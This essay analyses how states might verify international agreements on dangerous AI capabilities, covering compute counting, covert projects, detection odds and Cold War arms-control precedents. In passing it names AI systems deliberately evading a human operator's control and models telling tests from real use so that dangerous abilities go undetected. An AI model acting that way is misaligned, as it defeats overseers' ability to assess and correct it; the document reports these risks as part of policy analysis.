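# International agreements on dangerous AI capabilities, and early promises not to run secret projects

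## What an agreement on dangerous AI capabilities would have to check

An international agreement on dangerous AI capabilities would bind several states to rules about which AI systems they and their companies may build, spread or use. It would cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and specifically capabilities of concern, which are abilities that states consider dangerous enough to need joint rules. Candidates include breaking into defended computer networks and automating AI research. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, adds discovering novel pathogens and deliberately evading a human operator's control. The field consists largely of proposals so far. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight that spell out how states might check and enforce such rules.

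Checking compliance is a large part of the difficulty of such an agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that holds back while its rival carries on may end up weaker and hardly any safer. Each side will therefore want evidence about the other, and the technology to be checked includes both enormous buildings and computer files.

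### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The network processes examples, and after each mistake the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next answer is slightly better.

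The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or programming. Post-training takes less computing power than pre-training but a good deal of human labor. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, such as a web browser or a memory, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

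Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. Newer "reasoning" systems use more computing power during inference to work through intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them solve harder problems. The same weights can therefore do more or less, depending on how much computing power their owner uses to run them.

Compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI systems, has a convenient unit. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total for a training run measures the run's size. The arithmetic is simple:

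chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running)

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of how to find hidden chips, works through a case of 10^27 FLOP. The chip in the example performs 1,979 trillion operations a second, a rated speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. Over 740 days, the run needs about 19,800 chips. Someone in a hurry could finish in half the time with twice as many. (Because chips differ in power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents.)

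The remaining ingredient is algorithms, which include the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and the settings of that procedure. Better algorithms get the same result with fewer operations. If an improvement cut the run above to a tenth of its size, about 2,000 chips would be enough.

### What leaves a trace

| Part of the work | What it consists of | What an outsider might notice |
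|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufactured goods | Production, sale, shipment |
| Data center | Building, power supply, cooling | Construction, heat, electricity use |
| Training run | Weeks or months of computation on many chips | A large power draw, but little about the content |
| Inference | Computation each time someone uses the model | Power draw, plus the answers if the model is public |
| Weights | A file | Almost nothing, since a copy leaves the original in place |
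| Algorithms and training data | Ideas, code, files | Almost nothing, unless someone publishes or talks |

Researchers therefore focus on hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that compute can be detected, counted and withheld, whereas anyone with access to data and algorithms can easily copy them. Large computing sites also use considerable power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that a site with 20,000 chips needs roughly 30 megawatts. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) calls a large frontier training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", which can produce evidence before the model is finished.

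Facilities that are visible in principle may still go unnoticed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to identify the facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The search looked only for large sites, and a determined intelligence service would do better, but the result gives some idea of how much an interested outsider can miss when nobody is trying very hard to hide.

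Finding a data center doesn't show whether it is being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or serve a military program. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that outsiders would struggle to distinguish these uses by measuring things like power consumption if the operator wanted to mislead them. A missile inspector can count missiles, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), an inspector standing in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

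### Rules on capability, on inputs and on use

States could write rules about what a model can do, what goes into making it, or how people use it. A capability rule might forbid any model that can design a new pathogen. An input rule might limit the number of chips in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training as well as dangerous research. A use rule might require safety tests before a company offers a model to millions of people, or keep certain models out of military service.

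Capability matters most because the danger comes from it. A small, cheap model that can shut down a power grid is a worse problem than a huge one that can only translate poetry. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, likewise defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute. The report excludes military AI and doesn't represent any government's position, but it suggests that Chinese and Western experts can start from the same kind of definition.

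Input rules are attractive because inspectors can count inputs, but they work only as long as inputs predict capability, and that relationship changes. Better algorithms let the same number of chips produce a more capable model, and extra inference can add abilities without a new training run. Daley therefore treats a limit on training compute as a rule about a warning indicator rather than about capability. Rules on use have a different weakness, which is that they apply to a model that already exists, and anyone who steals its weights has not agreed to follow them.

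Capability is hard to check directly because nobody can yet determine it from a model's weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges the available techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. That leaves testing, which provides weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what a model does in the world. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected. A model's capabilities can also change after testing if an operator connects it to better tools or gives it wider permissions.

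All of this assumes that the tester has the right model. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but Baker and colleagues list several things such a test would miss. It would not cover models a company or an army uses only internally. A dishonest developer might recognise the tester, perhaps from the questions or the internet address, and supply harmless answers. And if the chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, that may show only that the public version has safeguards, which the owner can remove.

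Sharing the tests could also help a rival build the capabilities they measure. The Carnegie Endowment warns that, in some areas, working out how to test for a capability is close to working out how to build it. Two rival states therefore could not simply exchange their full tests on biological weapons.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party is doing. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. The difference matters because a state can have excellent information and still face a hard judgment. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a study for the US Congress, describes the final evaluation as more political than technical. Treaty language may be vague and the evidence incomplete, and political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity is serious. Under the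 traditional American standard, a treaty was effectively verifiable if the United States expected to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond.

States can do some monitoring without permission through national technical means, which are their own ways of watching other states from outside, such as satellites, radar and the interception of signals. They would operate most of these systems with or without a treaty. For some purposes these means are enough. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water relied on them alone (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). For AI, they might reveal a large building that uses a suspicious amount of electricity, but they would seldom reveal what the model inside can do unless spies had gained access to documents or people.

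A verifier can ask for more when the other side cooperates. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into two tasks. The first is to confirm that a party's declared uses of large-scale compute are what the party says they are. The second is to establish that there are no other uses, either during unaccounted-for hours at a known data center or at an undisclosed site. A party that cheats will choose whichever route is least likely to be discovered, so even perfect inspection of every declared building would achieve little if that party could put 20,000 chips somewhere else.

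### Secret projects and secret methods

A covert project is an AI project that its owner hides from parties entitled to know about it. A no-secrecy commitment is a promise not to run AI projects that other parties cannot detect. The promise concerns whether projects exist, so it need not require anyone to publish weights or methods.

A project is covert if its existence is hidden from the other parties to the agreement, whether or not its methods are secret. Suppose a government trains a model in a data center it has declared. The other parties know where the data center is, how many chips it holds and that a training run is under way. This project is not covert, even though the government keeps the algorithms secret and never lets the weights leave the building. If another government trains a model on undeclared chips in a disused factory, its project is covert even if it uses only methods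 from published papers.

*ai 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a proposal for a US–China deal, divides the matter further into three questions: who gets to see algorithmic secrets, who gets enough access to the data centers to be confident of what is running there, and who learns about experiments and training runs, and how soon. Two states could, for example, promptly tell each other about their training runs without sharing any algorithms.

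They would have good reasons for such restraint. Companies depend on their methods for income, and anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole model. Publication would also help the secret projects that the promise is meant to prevent, since covert laboratories could read the papers too. Cryptography may make it possible to check for such projects without exposing methods or weights. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, along with proof that it used the right program and data.

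The separation will be imperfect. Daley points out that even dry records can be revealing. A series of reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. So even a government that cares only about protecting its methods may resist disclosing how many chips it has.

A model becomes a covert project when its owner conceals it from parties that an agreement entitles to know about it. It is not covert just because the public has never heard of it. AI companies routinely use models internally before, or instead of, releasing them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know particularly little about these models.

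### Who leads in late 2026

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference reported that some frontier systems had matched or exceeded human baselines on particular types of task, with continued gains in software engineering. It said that misuse of AI, including crime, and risks to critical systems were already causing real harm. It described catastrophic risks, such as loss of control over highly autonomous systems, as potentially far-reaching but insufficiently understood. This diagnosis is more cautious than most advocates of a treaty would give, but the conference still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

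The United States leads China in the capabilities of its AI models, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI*, a September report for the Associated Press by Chan and Castillo (2026). It quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". Estimates of the gap depend on how it is measured. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). On November 27, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models risked falling up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. The two figures need not conflict, since a few points of performance can represent months of work.

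A narrow gap between the United States and China makes a joint rule worth having, because neither government can assume that its own restraint would stop the other. It also makes cheating worth considering, because a few months of undetected work could change who is ahead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China, so Beijing might have to answer for many more companies. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss frontier AI safety at their September dialogue.

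Negotiators would first have to decide whether a ban on secret projects must come before everything else. Older arms agreements offer some evidence on this question. Negotiators would then name the capabilities, choose the kind of agreement and word the promise. After that, the parties would have to count chips, check declared data centers, limit the spread of chips and models, and decide what to do when one party suspects another of cheating.

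## Why a ban on secret projects may have to come first

Before anyone has agreed which AI capabilities to forbid, a government could promise not to run secret AI projects. The argument for making this promise first has five steps.

1. States accept limits on AI only if they expect to discover cheating in time to respond.
2. To discover it, they need a trusted starting point. Each party makes a baseline declaration, a first full statement of its chips, data centers and projects, and inspectors compare what they see later against it.
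3. If a party hid chips or projects before making its declaration, the declaration is wrong, and so is every comparison that rests on it.
4. A government can forgo a hidden project cheaply while it doesn't yet have one. Once the project exists, its owner has something to lose and its rivals have to find it.
5. Governments should therefore make the promise early, before they have much to hide.

The opening premise has some historical precedent. War on the Rocks recalls that the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, which required intrusive checks. The baseline list of chips matters because inspectors use it to catch violations. If the list is complete, every chip that leaves the factory has to turn up at a listed site, and inspectors can notice when one goes missing. They would not notice a chip that disappeared before the list was made, and its owner never has to divert anything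 from a site under inspection.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) comes closest to making this argument. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that by the time governments decide to restrain AI, they will no longer be able to. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and they may keep others in military data centers that they won't open to inspectors. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett advises acting before the evidence is clear. The paper recommends practical steps, such as tracking chips and exchanging the locations of major data centers, but it does not recommend a promise against secret projects.

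Under the heading "Dubiously enforceable promises", Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) recommends that governments promise early not to use powerful AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. This is different from promising not to run secret projects. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for building verification tools now so that governments have the option later (Amodo makes such hardware, so it has a commercial interest). Plenty of people want to prepare early, but the case for also making an early promise still needs defending.

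### How likely detection must be

Take keeping the agreement as the zero point. A party that cheats and gets away with it gains G. A party that the others catch in time loses L, which includes any sanctions and the loss of an agreement that was benefiting it. If p is the chance of timely detection, then

expected gain from cheating = (1 − p) × G − p × L

This equals G − p × (G + L), which falls below zero when

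p > G / (G + L)

If a party would gain 9 by cheating undetected and lose only 1 if caught, the probability of detection, p, must exceed 0.9 to deter it. If the other parties could raise the penalty to 9, p would only need to exceed 0.5. Detection counts toward p only if it comes before the cheater has won.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same logic to two countries that agree to pause frontier development. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so p has to exceed only 0.32. The difference between 0.32 and 0.9 comes entirely from the assumed payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. A government convinced that the first country to build vastly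 superhuman AI will dominate the rest would probably put the gain and loss nearer to 9 and 1.

Even 0.32 is less comforting than it sounds. At that level a cheater still succeeds 68% of the time, and the average return is just poor enough that a calculating government would decline the gamble. Holding the success rate down to 10% takes far more monitoring. In Gan's model, discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, and a country has a window of w months in which a discovery still helps:

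p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

With a window of 12 months, a p of 0.32 requires about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average. A p of 0.9 requires about 0.19 a month, which is six times as much monitoring and more than three times the maximum that either country in the example would agree to pay for.

Gan also assumes that every violation inspectors find is real. Game theorists have studied arms inspections since the Cold War, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models that allow for false alarms as well as missed violations. False alarms raise the threshold because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest party has a chance a of being falsely accused and losing the full L, the condition becomes p > (G + a × L) / (G + L). A false-alarm rate of 10% raises Gan's threshold from 0.32 to 0.39. A sloppy baseline would also lead to more false alarms, since inspectors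 who find an unlisted chip can't easily tell a clerical error from a violation.

A cheater can also choose when to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalizes an early model by Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and the other player can count the inspections. A cheater can likewise choose the site where detection is least likely. If monitors would catch, say, 95% of cheating at declared data centers but only 20% elsewhere, the relevant p is 0.2, which is too low even under the favorable assumptions of Gan's example.

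The longer a pause lasts, the harder it becomes to deter a secret program. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both sides keep acquiring compute during the pause, so a secret program that starts later moves faster. After a year of perfect compliance the follower would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The monitoring needed to deter it doubles over those two years, and after month 18.9 it is more than either country would accept. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The United States and China may be fairly close to that case.

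### What a year of delay costs

Suppose a state has 10 million AI chips, doubles its stock every year and hides 5% of whatever it has when monitoring starts. From then on, every new chip goes to a monitored site. These numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Year | Total chips if growth continues | Hidden if monitoring starts in year 0 | Hidden if monitoring starts in year 1 | Hidden if monitoring starts in year 1 with a freeze on new chips |
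|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 0.5 million (5%) | Monitoring has not started | Monitoring has not started |
| 1 | 20 million | 0.5 million (2.5%) | 1 million (5%) | 1 million of 20 million (5%) |
| 2 | 40 million | 0.5 million (1.25%) | 1 million (2.5%) | 1 million of 20 million (5%) |
| 3 | 80 million | 0.5 million (0.6%) | 1 million (1.25%) | 1 million of 20 million (5%) |

A year's delay doubles the hidden stock from half a million chips to a million. If the monitored stock keeps growing, the hidden chips become a smaller share of the total in both cases, with the late start always one year behind. Under a freeze, the hidden million remains 5% of the total for as long as the chips last, so negotiators who want a freeze need a better baseline than those who let growth continue.

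They may still have good reasons to want the freeze. Growth in compute shrinks the hidden share, but it also gives every party more compute for a sudden breakout, which shortens the response time in Gan's model. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the last date at which the countries in the model would still cooperate moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A freeze would therefore help against a party that seizes its declared chips and races, but it would also make an old hidden stock more valuable to its owner.

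Dilution also protects less than the percentages suggest. It makes it harder for a hidden project to keep up with the declared ones, but some dangers depend on reaching a fixed level of capability. The training run of 10^27 FLOP described earlier needed about 19,800 chips for 740 days. Half a million chips of the same kind, used equally well, could finish it in about a month. The compute needed for a given level of capability also falls each year, by between threefold and sixtyfold according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slowest of those rates, half a million chips could do after two years what 4.5 million could have done at the start, provided the hidden team could discover or steal the better algorithms.

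The constant 5% is the assumption most open to doubt. A government that wanted half a million secret chips, whatever the date, would gain nothing from the delay, and its hidden share would start at 2.5% instead of 5%. But Barnett's worry about stockpiling suggests that the share could rise as a ban came closer. News of serious negotiations might itself prompt the hiding of chips. An early promise wouldn't entirely avoid this, but it would leave less time between the news and the rule.

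### Necessary, cheaper or merely useful

People who say that the promise should come first could mean three different things. They might mean that without it, later verification will be impossible, or that it will be possible but much more expensive and intrusive. Or they might mean only that the promise is a useful signal of intent, which would make further talks easier.

The claim that the promise is necessary is the hardest of these to defend, because one workable route without it would refute the claim. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think such a route exists for rules about computing in data centers. Even assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms may improve quickly, they expect verification to become possible within a few years of serious effort. Their scheme would need special-purpose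 hardware in data centers and a facility, checked by all sides, where private computations could run. Neither depends on states having made a promise years earlier. But the scheme does require inspectors to know where the data centers are, so the problem of finding hidden ones remains.

Barnett, who is more pessimistic, thinks the problem of chips in hidden facilities would be easier to reverse than that of chips spread widely around the world. A government could bring hidden chips back into the system, although it would take a lot of political will. Models are harder to account for, because a finished frontier model needs only a few chips to run, and the weights of the leading open models take up roughly one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even if a government confessed to a secret project and surrendered every chip,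 its rivals couldn't be sure that it hadn't kept a copy of a model trained on them. This is the best argument for the necessity claim. It also changes the deadline, because the promise would have to come before secret projects produced dangerous models, while a few missing chips before then would be tolerable.

The claim that an early promise would make later verification much cheaper is easier to support. Harack and colleagues find that near-term action, including research and changes in state policy, can reduce both the expense of later verification and the security worries that go with it. They don't single out a promise, but an honest early baseline would plausibly have the same effect, since inspectors with fewer hidden chips to look for need fewer searches. The price of monitoring can also determine whether countries reach an agreement at all. In Gan's example, halving it makes cooperation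 last until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9, and doubling it means that the countries never agree. If an early promise changed the price that much, it would be close to necessary for an agreement, but nobody has shown that it would have so large an effect.

### Is an unverified promise just cheap talk?

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, so a liar will send it as readily as an honest party. A promise not to run secret projects looks like a clear example. In Gan's game without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, and a promise alone doesn't change the payoffs. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their draft agreement because the parties don't trust one another.

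This objection seriously weakens the claim that an early promise is necessary. If an unverified promise doesn't stop governments from hiding chips, any workable agreement has to cope with hidden chips anyway, so the promise was never essential. If the promise does stop them, something about it must make hiding chips less attractive.

An early promise might help by increasing the penalty for getting caught. A government that has made no promise may only be embarrassed when a rival finds its secret data center. If it has promised not to run secret projects, other states can cite the breach when they impose sanctions or withdraw from their own commitments. If that raised the penalty from 1 to 3 in the 9-to-1 example, the chance of detection needed to deter a secret project would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. The effect could also be close to zero, because a government that expects to win the race outright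 may not care much about its reputation afterwards.

A promise might also have an effect inside the government that makes it. Forethought imagines the US Congress passing a bill full of promises to other nations, and expects that this would make the US somewhat more likely to keep them. A law against secret projects would give engineers a specific violation to report and give officials grounds for refusing to approve a secret project's budget. This helps most in countries where engineers can safely report violations and officials can refuse.

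Promises can do more once monitoring exists. Gan finds that even with enough monitoring to deter a lone cheater, a race remains a stable outcome, because each country will race if it expects the other to. A country that intends to comply then wants its rival to know, and has little reason to lie, so a promise could help both sides settle on restraint. This supports making the promise when monitoring begins, but gives little reason to make it years earlier.

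An early promise is more believable if it comes with information that others can check. Barnett suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of their major data centers and updates on the capabilities of internal models. Giving a false list of locations would be risky because the other country could check it with satellites. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recommends starting with regular exchanges of information between technical experts. It would postpone red lines until the two governments had rebuilt some trust. On that view, a formal ban on secret projects may be too much to ask for at the start. The harm from waiting depends on how much each side hides in the meantime, and neither side knows how much the other is hiding.

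### Honest governments and leading ones

Honest governments may end up worse off if they keep a promise that dishonest ones ignore. This is a serious danger for a pause in development. In Gan's example, a country that waits while its rival advances ends up with 0.6, compared with 1.0 in an open race. A promise not to run secret projects is less demanding, since a party can keep it and still develop AI at full speed in declared data centers. The party does give up surprise and accept some extra risk that others will spy on or attack sites they now know about.

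An honest government may even want the early record for its own protection. As Barnett points out, a state with no secret research program still has to convince its rivals that it has none. Invoices and building plans collected as the chips arrive would be more persuasive than a reconstruction five years later, when suppliers' old records may be harder to retrieve.

The leader in the race has more to lose from giving up secrecy. *Secret Innovation*, a political science study of public research, notes that small, secretive teams in American national security agencies conceived satellites and the internet. In its model, secrecy helps risky projects survive their early phase, when managers in an open institution would refuse to approve them. This mostly benefits pilot studies and prototypes, which a promise about large projects could exempt. The leader also benefits from keeping its methods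 secret, which a promise not to run secret projects would still allow. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower picks up knowledge from the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

Hiding the project itself does bring some advantages. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the people running a project to build AGI (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) will keep quiet for fear of public backlash and of competitors racing harder. They may also fear that someone will shut them down. Promising not to run secret projects would give up these advantages, so a leader with a comfortable margin might reasonably refuse. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that international cooperation may be unnecessary if, for example, strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserve the American lead. The case for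 promising is better when the lead is narrow. The advantages that make a leader reluctant to promise also make the promise a stronger signal, because a liar would want to keep them, at least if others have some chance of checking.

### Could spies and chip counts do the job?

States already spy on one another, and they could do more of it without needing promises from anyone. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including a group meant to find or prevent covert projects. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret program without anyone noticing.

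Outside observers can seldom tell what a data center is computing, and they may not find it at all. Baker and colleagues warn that search methods would struggle to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, if their operators also kept good security. There may also be fewer insiders who could reveal a secret project, if AI systems do most of the work. That would weaken the common view, considered in *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, that a company couldn't conceal a rapid acceleration of its research because hundreds of employees would know.

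Chip tracking is a stronger alternative. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. A system that tracked chips from the factory onward would need no promise about the past, but it would not be enough until the old chips became unimportant. Suppose again that a stock of 10 million chips doubles every year, and that monitors know nothing about the original 10 million. After three years, those chips would still be 12.5% of the total. It would take about four years and four months for them to fall to 5%, the share at which the state in the earlier example began.

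In practice, monitors would know a good deal about the old chips. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. If that is right, states could start verifying chips without an earlier promise, contrary to the claim that one is necessary. But the remaining 1% of 20 million chips is 200,000, enough to complete the 10^27 FLOP run in about ten weeks. If an early promise led even some owners of those chips to declare them, inspectors would have fewer places to search.

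## How earlier arms agreements dealt with concealment

The argument for an early promise not to run secret projects is that countries should agree to openness before they agree to limits. American and Soviet leaders disagreed from the 1950s on about which should come first, and other agreements set limits with very little openness. This history only partly supports the argument. Limits mostly held where each side could already see what was being limited, but governments rarely agreed to open up before they had settled the limits.

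### Open Skies

On July 21, 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. The proposal, known as Open Skies, would not have limited any weapons. In a later letter to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, Eisenhower described it as "a first step".

At the buffet that evening, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected Eisenhower's plan. An American diplomat's record, the *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955), put the Soviet reaction at "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only help two intelligence services confirm the scraps of information they already had. He argued that the way to reduce tension was to reduce arms, and that the plan would leave them as they were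 or even let them grow. His objection was reasonable, and a government that proposes openness about AI without also proposing limits on it can expect to hear it again.

Khrushchev had his own inspection plan, which the Soviets had proposed that May. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower offered to accept it if the Soviets would accept his, and Khrushchev "ran out" without replying. Some Americans also disliked Eisenhower's plan. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" reconnaissance.

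Despite the refusal, the United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union in 1956 and added photographic satellites in 1960. State Department historians recount that Khrushchev had been claiming a large force of intercontinental missiles. The photographs showed that he had very few. The United States got much of the information Open Skies would have provided, without an agreement.

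### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground followed five years of failed attempts to ban them all. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out what a full ban would require. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), they concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

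The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing for nearly three years while they negotiated. They had not agreed on any inspections, so for underground tests the moratorium was close to an unverified promise. American officials worried about secret Soviet tests, but Moscow broke the moratorium openly, with a radio announcement on August 30, 1961. The promise delayed further tests but did not keep the Soviet government from resuming them once it changed its mind.

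The negotiators' main trouble was that an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Somebody would have to go and look at the suspicious ones. American officials initially wanted 20 inspections a year, which would have covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory and so implies about 100 of them. Suppose that inspectors chose among 100 tremors at random and always recognized a test when they visited one:

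| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first, so their odds would have been better. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven inspections, according to a chronology in TIME, and the Soviet Union was talking of two or three. The difference mattered, but neither number came from a calculation. Daley calls each a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, and the historian Nancy Gallagher explains disputes over adequate verification the same way.

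Sloppy diplomacy made the dispute over inspections worse. The American negotiator Arthur Dean held two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of its records on the talks, the Soviets came away expecting the United States to accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that the figure had been eight to ten. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but when the final talks began in Moscow that July, Khrushchev refused to allow any. The three governments settled for banning the tests they could detect from outside. They kept testing underground, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made such tests routine.

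Khrushchev complained that more than three inspections would amount to spying. He had a point, because American officials saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. He also admitted in his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country that trails in AI may be just as reluctant to show its rival how far behind it is.

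Seismologists eventually made progress less directly. In 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, which drew members from both sides of the Cold War, began designing a shared system for detecting underground tests. It ran large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its monitoring system uses concepts that the group developed. The technical work came before the treaty and required participants to promise only that they would cooperate on seismology. But it took two decades, and Daley notes that the group could rely on existing arms-control institutions.

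### The concealment clauses of 1972

On May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty) confined missile defenses to small areas. The Interim Agreement on offensive arms froze the building of fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles.

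Both agreements contain the same article on concealment. Each party would monitor the other by national technical means, would not interfere with the other's means, and would not use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. By then both countries had been flying reconnaissance satellites for about ten years. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department history, says that intensive research had gone into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Negotiators therefore limited things that a satellite could count.

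The ban on concealment came on the same day as the limits, and it protected an ability to observe each other that both sides already had. This sequence counts against the view that a promise not to run secret projects must come first. The ban was also much narrower than such a promise. A party could hide anything that the agreements did not cover, and neither had to change its existing construction or assembly practices. The Americans were uneasy enough about covered submarine yards to make a separate statement about them.

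The 1972 Interim Agreement banned new land-based launchers without stating how many the United States and the Soviet Union already had. The two countries first published an agreed count, of 1,054 for the United States and 1,398 for the Soviet Union, when they signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. American satellites had made the missing declaration tolerable for those seven years.

The clause did not end Soviet concealment, but it may have helped to limit it. A State Department report that the U.S. Senate printed in its 1979 hearings describes a substantial increase in Soviet concealment during 1974. None of it prevented the United States from checking compliance, but American officials feared that more would, and they raised the matter with the Soviets. By early 1975 concealment had stopped growing, though the existing concealment continued. *Principal Findings* (Senate Select Committee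 on Intelligence, 1979), a report on how well the United States could monitor SALT II, credits the halt to vigorous American pressure in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private forum that the two countries had set up for compliance questions. The timing is consistent with that explanation, although the Soviets may simply have finished the work they were concealing.

The commission also handled smaller questions. In 1973 the United States noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile sites. The Soviets said the silos were for launch control, and further intelligence supported this, but the United States did not drop the matter until early 1977. Another inquiry concerned a Soviet air-defense radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests. The activity stopped soon after the United States complained.

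The worst surprise for the United States came from a Soviet missile deployment it could see. The Soviets fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into a slightly enlarged version of an older silo. American negotiators had hoped that limits on silo dimensions would restrain missile size, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged that the SS-19 had got around this safeguard. As algorithms improve, rules on AI chips could similarly fail to restrain AI capabilities.

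### Encrypted tests and the Krasnoyarsk radar

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, back to its engineers. American listening stations recorded these signals and used them to estimate characteristics such as a missile's size. Encryption made the signals useless to outsiders.

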